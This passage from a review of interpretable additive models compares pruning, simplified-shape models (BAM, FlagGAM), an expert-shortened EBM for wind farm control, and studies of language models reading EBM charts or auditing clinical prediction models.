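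These results favour pruning, but pruning can also hide an effect, as the best-first EBM did with race. GAMI-Net could easily prune the asthma curve, for example. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma and the curve lowers their score by 0.5 compared with everyone else. Removing the curve would raise the average cross-entropy by only about 0.001, which would exceed GAMI-Net's 1% tolerance only if the model's loss were below about 0.11. Predicting the average death rate for every patient gives a loss of 0.34 on these data, and a model with an AUC of 0.86 is unlikely to get near 0.11.

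GAMI-Net might therefore delete the asthma curve. That would accidentally remove much of the dangerous effect, but nobody would learn that the effect existed, and retraining could move part of it into the lung disease curve. It is safer to train a model with all the curves, have experts review them once, and then shorten the list.

### Simpler shapes

Some researchers simplify the charts. Koike considers the surfaces of EBMs and NODE-GAM too irregular to check, so his bivariate additive model (BAM) limits each surface to one hill or valley, which may be steeper on one side than the other. Eight numbers describe each surface (its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle and four widths), whereas an EBM surface can have 4,096 separate values.

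Koike supports the claim about irregularity with an example, an EBM for the Titanic data, rather than a test on readers. The data cover only 712 passengers, so some of the irregularity is probably noise from a small sample. Even so, Koike had to cut the number of pairs to a tenth of the default to keep the figure manageable. The purification tests by Lengerich and colleagues also suggested that the surfaces were noisy.

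The next table compares a BAM with 15 terms to EBMs with and without pairs, all from Koike's experiments.

| Dataset | Measure | EBM with pairs | EBM without pairs | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | RMSE | 0.462 | 0.550 | 0.589 |
| Bikeshare | RMSE | 49.4 | 99.8 | 66.0 |
| Wine | RMSE | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.721 |
| Titanic | AUC | 0.865 | 0.857 | 0.869 |
| Adult | AUC | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.912 |
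| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.829 | 0.824 |

On four of the six datasets, BAM did worse than an EBM that used only single-feature curves. On California Housing, its error was 27% higher than that of the EBM with pairs. It did best on the smallest dataset, Titanic, but its lead was much smaller than the variation between test splits. BAM's terms can also share features, so a reader may still have to combine several hills to see the effect of age.

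*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) replaces free curves with rules. For a yes-or-no outcome, a numerical feature gets at most two rules, one for low values and one for high values, and each must pass a statistical test. On records of liver patients, one rule flags a bilirubin level of at least 5.94. Of the 62 patients it flagged, 58% had the most advanced stage of the disease, compared with 35% of all patients. A doctor can remember such a rule and compare it with the normal range. But two such rules can't show a dip in the middle of a feature's range, so FlagGAM would miss the drop at 332.

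FlagGAM's AUC was 0.003 to 0.017 lower than that of an EBM without pairs on six classification datasets, and its RMSE was 2% to 11% higher on three regression datasets. Zhao and Welsch emphasise its stability when data are missing. When they deleted half the input values from the test cases, FlagGAM's AUC fell by an average of 0.039 on three datasets, compared with 0.052 for the EBM. Because the EBM started higher, the two ended up almost level, at about 0.825 and 0.822. When they instead added noise to half the numerical values, the EBM stayed slightly ahead, at 0.845 compared with 0.841.

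Kacprzyk and van der Schaar propose models that combine curves with ordinary arithmetic and use each feature only once. Torque, for example, is the product of a distance, a force and the sine of an angle. A GA²M needs up to three curves and three surfaces to model torque and explains only 98.1% of the variance, while a formula with a single curve, for the angle, can represent it exactly. Such formulas work well for relationships like those in physics, but few hospital or credit datasets are likely to follow one this short.

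### Experts shorten an EBM

In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) had experts decide which terms of an EBM to keep. An offshore wind farm can help balance the electricity grid by producing more or less than it scheduled, and the price it receives or pays depends on whether this helped. The researchers trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. They then trained the EBM to imitate the network's decisions, because operators rarely deploy controllers they can't understand.

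The full EBM had five curves and ten surfaces, one surface for each pair of inputs. The team kept only the effects that a market expert could justify to the grid operator. One curve raised the farm's output target whenever the farm had already produced more than its schedule. That makes sense if the farm is deviating on purpose, but if it is ahead because the wind is stronger than forecast, the curve would push it further ahead whatever the grid needed. The team replaced the curve with a surface that combines the farm's position with its forecast error.

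The final model had one curve and six surfaces. It explained 57% of the variation in the neural network's decisions, against 61% for the full EBM. The team simulated the last six months of 2023 with real data from a Belgian wind farm. Compared with no control, the neural network cut the cost of imbalances by 93%, the full EBM by 89%, and the final model by 80%, or 82% when its training gave more weight to the more valuable decisions. No wind farm has used the controller yet.

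The shorter model is easier to justify, but not necessarily easier to read. Six of its seven charts are heat maps, and the price estimate appears in three of them as well as in the only curve. Four features have no curve, so any main effects they have are in the heat maps, where they are hard to see. Bruninx and colleagues didn't test whether operators could understand the model.

The charts did lead to a useful check. The price curve showed an unexpectedly strong cut in output between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, so the researchers went back to the data and found that prices in this range were more likely to stay negative until settlement. They suggest that other companies' controllers react only at even lower prices, so there is less risk of everyone overreacting at once.

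### Language models as readers

In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) gave language models EBM charts as text listing value ranges and the height of the curve in each. The pneumonia model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so they had it summarize each chart separately and then summarize those summaries. They used 31 charts from six datasets, and for one task also flipped each chart upside down.

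| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the curve's height at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

Both models date from 2023, so these error rates are out of date. A more lasting concern is that a language model may repeat what it already knows instead of describing the chart. To test this, Bordt and colleagues swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male raised the chance of survival in the altered model, and noted that this was surprising. It also criticised the pneumonia model's curve for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, because the risk falls at very high levels. It suggested that the data included too few such patients or that they received more aggressive care. A clinician judged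 this answer accurate and potentially useful, but one person's opinion of one chart is limited evidence.

Language models may not need charts to check a model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a test in which a language model could only submit cases to a prediction model and see the results. The researchers planted flaws in 24 models, including boosted trees and neural networks, and the language model found them in 96% of the runs. It also described the models more faithfully than an additive approximation that an analyst fitted to them. A script written for this task also found nearly every flaw.

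This weakens the case for using an additive model just to find faults. However, only about one in nine of the unexpected relationships that the language model reported held in later patients, roughly twice the rate for random pairs. Removing a fault is also harder than finding it, though the owner of an EBM can do it by changing one number in a table. For their neural networks, the pneumonia researchers would have had to retrain without the patients with asthma, drop the feature, or alter the recorded outcomes.
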